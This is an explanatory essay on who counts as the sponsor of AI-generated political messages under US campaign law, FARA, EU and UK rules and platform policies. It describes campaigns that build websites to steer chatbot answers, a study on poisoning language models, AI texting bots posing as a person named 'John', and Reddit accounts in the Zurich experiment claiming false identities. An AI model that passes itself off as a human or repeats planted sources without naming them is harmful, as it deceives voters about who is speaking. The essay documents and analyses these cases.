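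The ban is narrow. The interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), explains that it covers two kinds of conduct. Federal candidates and their agents may not falsely claim to act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party, and nobody may falsely claim to act for a candidate or party in order to solicit money. The ban therefore doesn't cover a super PAC that clones an opponent's voice and says it paid for the recording. It also doesn't cover Steve Kramer's New Hampshire robocalls if, as he says, he sent them on his own initiative, because he was then not acting as a candidate's agent and he asked for no donations.

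The interpretive rule does not bind the public or the commission, and it creates no new rights or duties. Public Citizen could fairly say that it got the principle it asked for, since a campaign can no longer plausibly argue that the statute does not cover AI. But the statute adds nothing to the disclaimer rules, because it forbids speaking under someone else's name without requiring speakers to identify themselves.

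### Nineteen months without a quorum

Even the clear rules have gone largely unenforced. The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to issue advisory opinions, make rules or approve enforcement. It has had fewer than four since the start of May 2025, after President Trump fired the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub and two Republicans resigned. A third Republican left later that year, leaving only the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) noted that the agency lacked a quorum ahead of what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

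By December 2026 the backlog had passed 300 cases, and nearly a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The law remains in force. The commission can act on old violations once it has a quorum, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. In July 2026 the agency's staff reminded campaign treasurers, in *Don't forget your disclaimers!* (2026), to put the "paid for by" line on their billboards and yard signs, though the FEC could not at the time have penalised a treasurer who ignored the advice.

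The lapse matters more for AI than for yard signs because new technology raises unanswered questions. A texting vendor unsure whether its bot's messages need a disclaimer would normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, but the FEC could not issue one during the whole period in which such bots became common.

The Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7, 2026 on two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. In *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, Greenwood (2026) thought they would probably be confirmed. The commission would then have four members, two from each party. Major decisions need four votes, so all four members would have to agree.

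Two members of Congress have also asked the FEC to look at AI. On July 7, 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to the FEC, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the federal cybersecurity agency. Their letter, published by Rep. Lawler's office (2026), is about general-purpose chatbots that answer voters' questions, not about sponsors. It cites research from the 2024 election that rated more than a third of AI answers harmful or incomplete and 13 percent biased. Lawler and Gottheimer had already written to the main AI companies and concluded from the replies that voluntary safeguards were not enough. They asked the four agencies to coordinate, monitor the threat and press the companies about their testing.

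Disclaimer law does not help with that problem. When a voter asks a general-purpose chatbot who is running for sheriff and gets a wrong answer, no one has paid for the error, and the developer is the only party that could be named.

### State laws on AI in political advertising

The states have done much more. By the end of 2025, about 28 of them had laws on AI-generated or manipulated material in election messages, most of them passed since 2023. These laws mainly cover deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio of things a real person never said or did. Few cover the plain text that a campaign bot produces.

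Most of the statutes require a label, and a smaller number forbid the material for a period before an election. Wisconsin's 2024 law requires political committees and others who pay for certain political messages to disclose when those messages contain AI-generated content, with a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. Minnesota instead makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within set periods before voting if the depicted person did not consent and the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result.

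The laws also differ on who is responsible. Florida's 2024 statute puts the duty on the payer unusually directly. It requires a notice on political advertisements that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the advertisement is meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot measure. If the notice is missing, the person named in the ordinary "paid for" disclaimer as paying for, sponsoring or approving the advertisement commits a misdemeanour. Prosecutors can therefore use the disclaimer to identify whom to charge. A sponsor who omits both the notice and the disclaimer breaks two rules but is harder to find.

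Washington State lets candidates sue the sponsor of a message that fakes their appearance or speech, but generally shields the broadcaster or website that carried it. Minnesota's prohibition and a 2019 Texas law on deepfake videos apply to whoever makes or spreads the material, sponsor or not. California passed a law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, but a federal judge struck it down in 2025 along with a companion statute.

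Like New York's notice about synthetic performers, the AI labels do not identify who paid, so states usually apply their ordinary disclaimer rules to the same advertisement.

### On whose behalf: the European definition

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, defines a sponsor more broadly than American rules, which focus on who paid for the communication. Under the regulation, a sponsor is the person or organisation at whose request or on whose behalf someone prepares, places, promotes, publishes or disseminates a political advertisement. Payment usually indicates this relationship, but a party whose own staff produce its material can be a sponsor too.

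The regulation also defines political advertising by its purpose. It covers messages by or on behalf of political actors, and messages from anyone else that are likely and designed to influence elections, referendums or legislation. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt. Each advertisement must carry a label identifying the sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. A fuller notice must state how much was spent and where the money came from. Fines can reach 6 percent of annual turnover.

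Under these definitions, all four of Lakeshore Action's routes would probably need a label. The firm running 500 accounts and the influencer both provide a paid service on the super PAC's behalf, and it does not matter whether the platform received any money.

The largest platforms responded by leaving the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements "unworkable" and citing legal uncertainty. Both stopped selling these ads in the EU that autumn. They had several objections, including limits on the use of personal data to target voters, so their departure does not show that naming sponsors is by itself too burdensome. Political advertising was also a small part of their European business, so they gave up little revenue by leaving.

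Parties can still post for free, hire influencers and send messages, and the regulation still applies when they pay someone to do any of this. But Google and Meta no longer add new European political advertisements to their searchable libraries. Enforcement now depends more on parties, agencies and influencers declaring their own arrangements. New parties probably suffer most, because they have few followers and had relied on advertising to gain more.

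### When the name on the notice is a shell

Critics of payer disclosure can argue that it is easy to comply with the rules without revealing who supplied the money. A few donors can set up a group with a pleasant name and truthfully label its ads "Paid for by Citizens for a Better Tomorrow." If the group is a non-profit that does not publish its donors, the disclosure reports will also show only the group's name.

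Undisclosed influencer programmes hide even the shell from the audience. In June 2025 a liberal non-profit called Chorus reportedly offered dozens of Democratic influencers up to $8,000 a month. Wired reported that the contracts barred them from revealing their relationship with Chorus or with the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a network that financed the programme and does not disclose its donors. In 2023 the Texas Tribune reported that a company called Influenceable was recruiting young conservatives to defend Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, before his impeachment trial, without disclosing that they were being paid.

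Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) collects federal examples, most of them Democratic. In 2022, John Fetterman's Senate campaign paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi for a video mocking his opponent, Mehmet Oz, that did not mention the payment. In 2024, Priorities USA, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, expected to pay between $5,000 and $15,000 for a post and let the influencers decide what to say about the money. One of them, who earned perhaps a fifth of his income from political posts, said he sometimes disclosed the payments.

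Disclosure reports do not make up for missing disclaimers. The FEC decided in 2006 that paid bloggers needed no disclaimer, partly because the campaigns would report the payments. Campaigns now usually pay an agency, which pays the influencers. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying Village Marketing Agency nearly $4 million for "digital consulting", and the agency does not publish a list of the people it hired. Even if it did, a viewer would have to look up the filing weeks after seeing the post.

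The petition asks the FEC to require a disclaimer on any political communication that an influencer creates or promotes for a fee. The case for this is strong. Federal consumer protection guidance already calls for people to disclose when they are paid to recommend a face cream, and it is hard to see why a recommendation of a Senate candidate should be different. The FEC's earlier worry about amateur bloggers has less force when posts cost thousands of dollars. In 2024, after the Paxton reports, Texas adopted such a requirement for its own elections. However, a rule limited to influencers would need careful wording to reach the 500 automated accounts, because there is no individual influencer who took a fee. A simpler test would be whether anyone was paid to spread the message.

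None of this deals with the shell itself, but a law Arizona voters approved in 2022 does, by tracing donations to their source. Groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising there must identify the original donors of more than $5,000, even if the money passed through several organisations. The DISCLOSE Act, a federal bill that Democrats have introduced repeatedly since 2010, would require similar tracing and name a group's largest donors in its advertisements. It failed in the Senate in 2022 on a 49–49 vote. The European label, which has a line for the controlling entity, is meant to address the same problem, though control is easier to disguise than a bank transfer.

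Campaign Legal Center filed its petition in October 2025, when the commission could not act on it. Broussard is already sympathetic. In 2023, she and Weintraub wrote that the agency had "missed a golden opportunity" by exempting influencers. If the Senate confirms Stow and Woodson, she will need both their votes.

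## The view that whoever gives the orders should be named: foreign-agent registration

Foreign-agent laws are meant to identify who gave the instructions, rather than who gave the money as in Arizona's law. A government can otherwise reach voters through a hired firm without its name appearing anywhere. Supporters of this position think anyone who acts on a foreign government's orders should disclose it, whether a person or an AI writes the messages.

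The United States requires foreign agents to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 in response to Nazi propaganda. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the act's central purpose is to let the public know when information meant to influence American opinion and policy comes from a foreign agent, so that people can judge it with that in mind. The act doesn't stop foreign governments from addressing Americans or require them to be truthful.

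### How registration works

Under the Act, a foreign principal is the party for whom someone acts. The term covers foreign governments and political parties, as well as almost any person or company based abroad. A German advertising agency is a foreign principal just as much as a government that hires it.

An agent is someone who follows a foreign principal's orders, does what it requests, or works under its direction or control. This is looser than ordinary agency law, because a request is enough and payment isn't required. A federal appeals court said in 1982 that a request falls "somewhere between a command and a plea", which is a wide range. The Act also covers people who take instructions from an intermediary that a foreign principal largely finances or controls, so a government can't avoid it by hiring an agency that hires a subcontractor.

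The agent must also do certain kinds of work within the United States. The work can be political, such as trying to influence the American public about US policy or a foreign government's interests. It can also be publicity, public relations, political consulting, handling money for the principal, or representing it before US officials. A campaign to improve a country's image among American voters qualifies.

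Some agents are exempt, but they have to prove it. Diplomats don't have to register, nor do lawyers who represent a disclosed client in court or people engaged in private, nonpolitical trade. Scholars lose their exemption if they engage in political activities for the principal, so a think tank that publishes a foreign government's political arguments for that government can't claim it. Lobbyists for foreign companies may register under a different lobbying law instead, unless a foreign government is the main beneficiary.

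Everyone else must register within ten days of agreeing to act, and before starting work. They pay $305 for each foreign principal, file the contract, and report again every six months. They must also keep records for inspection, including the names and addresses of people they sent material to.

The material must carry a conspicuous label with the names of the agent and the foreign principal and a statement that the Justice Department has more information. The agent must also file a copy with the department within 48 hours of starting to distribute it. A willful violation of the Act is punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, but omitting the label is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $5,000 fine.

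An AI system cannot be the registrant, because the Act places its duties on a "person", defined as an individual or a body made up of individuals, such as a partnership or corporation. An individual also signs the forms under penalty of perjury, so the procedure depends on someone who can be punished. A registrant that uses a language model reports it, if at all, as one of its methods, as it would a mailing list.

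Automation reduces the number of individual statements filed, because employees who do more than clerical work for the foreign principal must each file a short one of their own. If a firm hired 200 people to argue with voters, all 200 would have to file, but only the few people running a bot would have to if the firm used one instead.

### Clock Tower X

The best-documented attempt to influence Americans through AI under this law comes from a registered agent, Clock Tower X, an Ohio firm owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), the firm signed a contract on September 8, 2025 with Havas Media Germany, part of a French advertising group, and registered ten days later. The contract lists the State of Israel as the supervising entity. YAC News campaigns openly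 for "human rights and resistance", and it disclosed that it used Claude, one of the chatbots in the story, to research and draft the article.

The official purpose of Clock Tower X's work was a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, which favours a less interventionist American foreign policy, highlighted its promise to produce "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning to influence how chatbots describe Israel. Clock Tower X also promised at least 50 million impressions a month and aimed 80 percent of its content at Gen Z.

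The contract was worth $6 million at first and $9 million from December 2025. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement with seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, for April to October. The widely quoted total of $46.5 million is the sum of that $31.5 million and the roughly $15 million the firm had already reported receiving. The schedule describes every payment as "Digital Advertising", which is no more informative than the "digital consulting" in campaign finance reports.

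Clock Tower X's filing on its own spending was more useful. *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money to His Longtime*, in the left-leaning Intercept, used it to show that $13 million had gone to Republican digital firms and allies of Parscale. That included $6 million for SparkFire, an AI company whose part in the campaign had not been public. Without the filing, reporters would have had little chance of connecting SparkFire to Israel.

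The campaign's websites look like those of independent organisations. In *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*, the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, counted 11 of them, including Allyvia on the military alliance, Paxpoint on peace and coexistence, and Truth About Iran. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, the sites published articles claiming that Iranians had celebrated the strikes, Shaw (2026) reported in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran for*, published by Sludge, which investigates money in politics.

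Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team wrote them for AI systems rather than people. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that the aim is to make facts "eligible" for retrieval.

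All the sites carry the label in the footer. The department's regulations call for the label at the beginning of printed matter but require only that it accompany material in other forms, so a footer is arguably enough. Parscale told the Examiner that his filings were public and showed a commitment to "transparency and compliance with the law". He argued that because the work matched US policy, it was not a foreign influence campaign, but the Act has no exemption for agents whose work matches US policy.

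### Texts from "Friends for Peace"

The texting campaign was much less transparent. On January 7, 2026, an Alabama mother named Jessica got a text from "John with Friends for Peace" asking for her views on Israel. They exchanged messages for three days. When she told him she got her news from X, he warned her about fake accounts and sent a video claiming that images of suffering in Gaza were fabricated. In *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts*, Responsible Statecraft said it could find no such organisation and doubted that John was a person.

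Clock Tower X's video carried the label, but John's opening text did not. In one conversation the magazine reviewed, the sender did acknowledge the support of Clock Tower X "on behalf of the State of Israel". A lawyer who specialises in the Act, speaking anonymously, said the texts themselves should carry the label. At about 165 characters, it is slightly longer than a standard text message.

By August 2026, the texts had reached millions of phones, according to WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), an interview with the Wall Street Journal reporter Maggie Severns. SparkFire advertises a 45 percent "conversion rate", which nobody outside the company appears to have checked. The Israeli news site Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) attributes nearly the whole budget to texting in its headline, though the campaign also paid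 for conservative media and outreach to influencers.

This is a clear case for attributing a bot's words to the party giving the orders. Israel hired Havas, Havas hired Clock Tower X, and Clock Tower X paid the company whose bot sent the messages. John's messages were part of the work Israel had ordered, whether or not any Israeli official read them.

### Other registered campaigns

Israel has used other contractors in similar ways. In August 2026, the New York production company Piro registered the website of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published 124 reports between August 6 and 14. The reports total more than 560,000 words, according to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), Ynet's summary of a Guardian investigation. They name no authors, and the Guardian could not find the institute as a legal entity anywhere. Most headlines are questions that someone might type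 into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?"

The technology outlet 404 Media ran three of the reports through an AI-text detector, which classed everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the finding is easy to believe given the rate at which the institute publishes 4,500-word reports. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* also found a file that makes the site easier for language models to read. The institute defends its missing bylines by pointing out that the label names the registrant and that the department has a copy of each report.

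That defence works for attribution. Hanover has no identifiable author, but it has a legal agent and a foreign principal, and a reader who scrolls to the bottom can learn who both are. The remaining complaint is that a name like "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" leads readers to expect scholars, and a footer does little to correct that.

Earlier, Havas had hired SKDKnickerbocker, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats, on a $600,000 contract to run what Responsible Statecraft called a bot farm. The firm ended its foreign-agent registration in August 2025. *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Starboard, a Trump fundraising vendor, registered on October 28, 2026, days before the midterms, for a $500,000 campaign.

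### When a chatbot repeats the source without the label

Drop Site, an independent outlet strongly critical of Israel's conduct in Gaza, published tests in July 2026. It asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft Copilot also cited Parscale's sites.

Drop Site then asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. According to Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About*, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site belonged to an Israeli campaign, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. Those prompts named the site, however, and even a chatbot that identified the sponsor may leave it out when the site is one of ten sources for a general answer.

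Other outlets could not get chatbots to cite the sites. Axios searched ChatGPT in April using language from one site, and the Examiner tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All these tests used only a few prompts, and chatbot answers vary between attempts, so the tests can't show how often Americans see Israel's material through chatbots.

Drop Site's headline also claims that Israel is "training" the chatbots, and the article cites an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden flaw in a language model. That study made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing how they describe a war. A simpler and better-supported explanation is that a chatbot searches the web, finds a page that matches the question, and summarises it.

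### Whose speech is the answer?

It is reasonable to argue that Perplexity's "Yes" was Israel's speech. Israel paid for pages designed to resurface in chatbot answers, and one did. If a sponsor is answerable for a texting bot's replies that it never read, because it chose the material and set the aim, then the same reasoning applies to Israel, which did both here. But Israel had no control over Perplexity, which did not act at Israel's request and could have cited Amnesty International. A newspaper that repeats a claim from an embassy's press release is influenced by the embassy, but the article is still the newspaper's. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" even without Allyvia, given how the question was worded.

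The answer looks more like the chatbot company's speech. Perplexity designed the search, presented the result as its own product, and was the only party that could have put a note beside the link. Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot on similar grounds. But that chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, whereas Perplexity summarises other people's writing on every subject, and it would be odd to conclude that the company holds a position on military aid.

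The remaining possibility is that the answer was nobody's speech, since no person decided that it should be "Yes". That is a fairly accurate account of how the answer came about. But under that rule of attribution, a government could turn its own labelled speech into nobody's speech by passing it through a chatbot, which is close to what the contract was for.

The Allyvia article is Israel's speech wherever a reader meets it, but the one-word answer is Perplexity's product. Perplexity is in the best position to keep the label attached, and the results from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini suggest that it could. The Act does not require Perplexity to do so, because it isn't Israel's agent. Congress could impose such a duty, though companies would probably challenge it as compelled speech.

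### State-aligned sources in chatbot answers

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that is hawkish on Iran and strongly supportive of Israel, has tried to measure how often chatbots cite foreign state media. In October and November 2025, its researchers wrote 20 questions on each of three conflicts: Israel and Hamas, Ukraine and Russia, and Taiwan and China. They worded each question in one neutral and two slanted ways, for a total of about 180 prompts. They gave these to ChatGPT 5.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 in separate chats, and ended every prompt with "Cite your sources."

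FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that 57 percent of the AI models' responses cited state-aligned propaganda. Russia's Pravda network and TASS news agency appeared in responses to 20 percent of the neutral questions on Ukraine. The models made repeated mistakes when the researchers asked them to identify the state-aligned outlets in a list of those cited. Claude, for example, missed Iran's Press TV.

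The headline figure depends heavily on how FDD classed one outlet. Its experts sorted the sources by hand and counted Al Jazeera, which Qatar largely funds, as state-aligned propaganda, but not the BBC. Al Jazeera came up for 52 percent of the questions, so classing it as a news organisation with a government patron would give a much lower total. FDD also deliberately slanted two-thirds of the prompts and demanded sources in all of them, which ordinary users often don't do.

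A citation doesn't mean that the chatbot adopted the source's view, either. FDD itself found that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to. It convincingly attributes the pattern largely to access rather than propaganda technique, because state outlets are free to read, while many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI companies' software. FDD recommends that developers rank state-aligned sources lower and label them in citations. That would extend something like the Act's label to outlets that have never registered, but developers would have to decide which outlets to label.

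The problem extends beyond foreign sources. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites and so has a commercial interest in the question, audited 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the answers cited a partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

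### The Russian bot farm

Registration depends on agents coming forward, which people running covert campaigns are unwilling to do. In July 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm on X. A deputy editor-in-chief at the state broadcaster RT had organised the development of its software, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the group behind it with the Kremlin's approval and money. The software used AI to create fake profiles, many of supposed Americans, that posted in support of Russian aims. Investigators seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts, and X suspended those that remained.

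The department didn't use FARA for this. FARA covers what agents do within the United States, and these operators were in Russia. The department instead argued that the FSB's use of American domain names broke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, and that paying for them broke money-laundering laws. Sanctions law applied only because the FSB was already under sanctions and had bought American services. It might not apply to GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents describe AI personas for influencing foreign opinion, if the company avoided American suppliers.

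Two months later, prosecutors did use FARA when RT worked through people in the United States. They charged two RT employees with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money, alleging that they had secretly put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that paid American commentators for videos.

The covert and registered campaigns share some techniques. The Russian accounts and "John with Friends for Peace" both presented a foreign government's message as coming from an invented person. The difference is that Clock Tower X's contract is on a public website, where reporters found it. Russia's campaign also had a much cheaper way to reach chatbots. Lawfare describes a test in which NewsGuard gave ten leading chatbots false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites run from Moscow. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time.

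### Enforcement since 2025

In a memo on February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" by foreign governments. She told the officials responsible for the Act to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance, and she disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Her stated reasons were to free resources for more pressing priorities and to end the risk of "weaponization" and abuse of prosecutors' discretion. Several of the Act's best-known prosecutions had involved people close to Trump, including his 2016 campaign chairman, Paul Manafort.

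Civil enforcement is weak. The department can write to someone who may need to register and can ask a court to order them to register, but it can't impose a civil fine if they don't. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a case against the casino developer Steve Wynn, that the government cannot force a person to register once the relationship with the foreign principal has ended. An AI campaign can send a million messages in a week and end well before a letter of inquiry arrives. The lawyer who thought the "Friends for Peace" texts needed a label expected such a letter to be the most likely response.

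Firms have kept registering anyway, as Piro and Starboard did in 2026. Registration costs little compared with a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it protects a firm against a later administration with different priorities. Firms that would lose their influence if they were named have less reason to comply.

### Too broad, and designed for pamphlets

Civil liberties groups have long complained that the Act covers too much. Since a request from any foreign person is enough, an American charity that holds a public meeting at a foreign partner's suggestion might have to register as a foreign agent. Nick Robinson of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law has argued that this breadth invites selective enforcement. In 2018, Republican members of a House committee asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, whether its work in China required it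 to register.

For automated campaigns, the bigger problem is the paperwork. The Department of Justice lists 38 filings of informational material by Clock Tower X between May 29 and August 2, 2026, ten of them on one day. Reporters who already know what they are looking for can use the registry as an archive, but few citizens will ever open it. The department also says that accepting a filing does not mean it has checked the contents.

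The rules fit live conversation even less well. The duty to file copies covers material that the agent expects to circulate among two or more people, such as a pamphlet, but a bot writes each reply for one person. A firm could reasonably argue that it need only file the opening text, and the public record would then omit the replies, where the persuasion happens. If the duty covered every reply, the department would receive millions of private conversations, including what voters said about their families and politics.

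Some critics would therefore keep FARA for lobbyists and publicists and write a separate statute for automated foreign campaigns. Such a law could require a label in the first message of every conversation, as Florida does for campaign texts, and require the bot's instructions and source material to be filed instead of individual messages. It could also cover operators abroad whose messages reach Americans. Prosecutors could then charge people who run foreign bot farms, though they would still have trouble arresting them.

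### The British scheme

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, created by the National Security Act 2023, began in July 2025. It applies only to work directed by foreign powers, meaning mainly governments, their agencies and ruling parties, so work for a private foreign company isn't covered. A request counts as a direction only if it is backed by pressure, such as a contract, payment or threat.

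Anyone a foreign power directs to carry out political influence activities in the UK must register the arrangement within 28 days. Stricter rules apply to countries that ministers specify, beginning with Russia and Iran. Anyone acting for one of these governments must register almost any activity it directs before starting, and faces up to five years in prison for failing to do so.

Under the British scheme, a public communication needs no registration if it is reasonably clear that a foreign power made or directed it. A sponsor can therefore either disclose the foreign power to the audience or register, whereas an agent under FARA must do both. The exemption gives the operator of a texting bot a reason to name the foreign government in its messages to voters.

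It would also miss a lot. The British definition of political influence requires a specific target, such as an election, a government decision or a member of Parliament. A campaign to make a country better liked might fall outside it, and so might websites written for chatbots. A British equivalent of Clock Tower X with a visible footer on every page would probably have had nothing to register, so reporters would have had no contract to read and would not have found the clause about GPT there.

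## The view that concealment matters more than sponsorship: platform rules

Registration and disclaimer rules work only if agents and payers identify themselves. Social media companies usually don't know who is behind an account, so their rules focus on whether accounts mislead people about who is speaking or how many speakers there are. The companies can often judge this from the accounts themselves. Supporters of this approach think this deception is the wrong that matters, regardless of who pays for the messages or their content.

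On this view, concealment matters because it changes what readers infer. Someone who sees forty posts against a new power line, apparently from forty local residents, will conclude that the line is unpopular nearby and may reasonably give that some weight. If one person wrote all forty with a language model, the posts are false evidence of local opinion, even if each is accurate and the writer means every word. Requiring the posts to name a payer would not correct that impression if nobody paid for them. A bot that announces itself as a bot does not create the same false impression, even if its readers never learn who funds it.

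This view ranks Lakeshore Action's four routes differently than US election law does. The 500 automated accounts, which need no disclaimer under that law, become the clearest violation. The paid influencer posts to her own followers under her own name, so she misleads nobody about who is speaking, and her failure to disclose the payment is a matter for other rules.

### What Meta and X prohibit

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, as it stood in late November 2026, prohibits complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same people. Users may not use these networks to deceive others about "the identity, or origin" of an audience or of the entity they represent. Meta calls the deception coordinated inauthentic behaviour when it is particularly sophisticated, false identities are central to it, and the operators use adversarial methods to escape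 detection or look authentic. If the operators work from a different country than their audience, Meta calls it foreign interference.

Meta's current text no longer prohibits deception about how popular something is or who owns or controls a page, and it no longer has a separate category for operations attributable to a government. Meta has also dropped the condition that a coordinated campaign must mainly seek to manipulate public debate, so a fake network selling face cream can now qualify. Advertisers face a broader ban, since Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* standard for them still covers deception about popularity and purpose.

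When Meta finds a network, it removes the fake accounts, pages and groups. If the operators had taken over a genuine community, Meta may remove the operators and leave the community in place.

X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans manufactured identities that people use to deceive, and lists AI-generated profile photos as one sign of them. It does not require real names. One person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes, and a social media manager may run several for a client without naming the client. The policy forbids buying likes, replies and follows, and using several accounts to post substantially similar content or to boost one another.

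X is stricter about software. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require anyone who runs an AI system that replies to people to get X's written approval first. Automated replies may go only to people who have shown they want them, with one reply per interaction and an easy way to opt out. The rules also make users "ultimately responsible" for what any application does with their account. That comes close to treating an AI's words as the speech of whoever uses it, but the account holder may be a contractor rather than the sponsor.

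X also has a label that marks an account as automated and links to the human-run account that manages it, according to X's *About automated account labels*. X says there that its automation rules require the label, but the April 2026 text of those rules does not mention it. The linked account may be pseudonymous, so a reader who follows the link may learn only that some human is in charge.

Penalties on X start with a puzzle or a request for a phone number. X can then reduce an account's visibility, block its links or suspend it. It suspends accounts permanently the first time it detects a severe violation. A user penalized for running several accounts may have to choose one to keep.

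Since November 2025, X has shown the country where an account is based, when it joined and its username changes. Users in countries that limit free speech can show only their region, and X updates the information on a delayed and random schedule to protect privacy, according to The Star's *X displays users' locations, fuelling scrutiny over political accounts* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that within days NewsGuard researchers had identified popular accounts that posed as American political enthusiasts but were based in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. Readers learned that these accounts had misrepresented themselves but still did not know who ran them or whether anyone was paying. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warned that the display exposes users to privacy violations and to repression by governments that pursue critics abroad.

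### Removing a network without finding its sponsor

In August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Around 200 of them had posted against AI data centres, arguing for example that the centres raise household electricity bills. X called the accounts "suspected Chinese" and suspended those that broke its authenticity policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no detail about the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other accounts were doing.

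A company that judges only whether accounts are fake can stay out of the argument over electricity prices. X did not have to dispute the posts, and it described the debate over data centres as legitimate. TechRadar observed that real data supports many of the concerns.

Meta has also removed networks without learning where they came from. In early 2024 it took down 1,326 Facebook accounts in one such network, aimed at Moldova and Madagascar. The Federal Election Commission could not have fined anyone in such a case, because it would not have known who was responsible. But outsiders must largely take Meta's word that the accounts were fake, since the login and device records that could prove it are private.

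### The Zurich experiment

The best test of the concealment view is a case in which the sponsor was respectable. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders awards the commenter a "delta".

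The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes their method. They filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community condition, a model trained on comments that won deltas wrote the reply. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes so that a fast reply would not look suspicious.

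Counts of the comments differ. The abstract mentions 1,061 posts that received a comment, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the widely reported total of 1,783 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that the moderators later released.

Personalised comments won a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-style ones 9 percent, against 3 percent for human commenters. The one-point difference between personalised and generic comments is too small to show that profiling people helped. The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers discarded more than half of their observations after the posts disappeared, the human figure includes every hurried reply, and a delta takes little effort to give.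 Their more relevant finding is that no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments.

Many of the comments misrepresented who was speaking. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent claimed a social, professional or experiential identity and that 65 percent appealed to personal experience, which the software did not have. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, and others as a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers behind the comments said they had reviewed each one before it was posted, so the words were clearly theirs, but attributing the comments correctly does not make them less deceptive.

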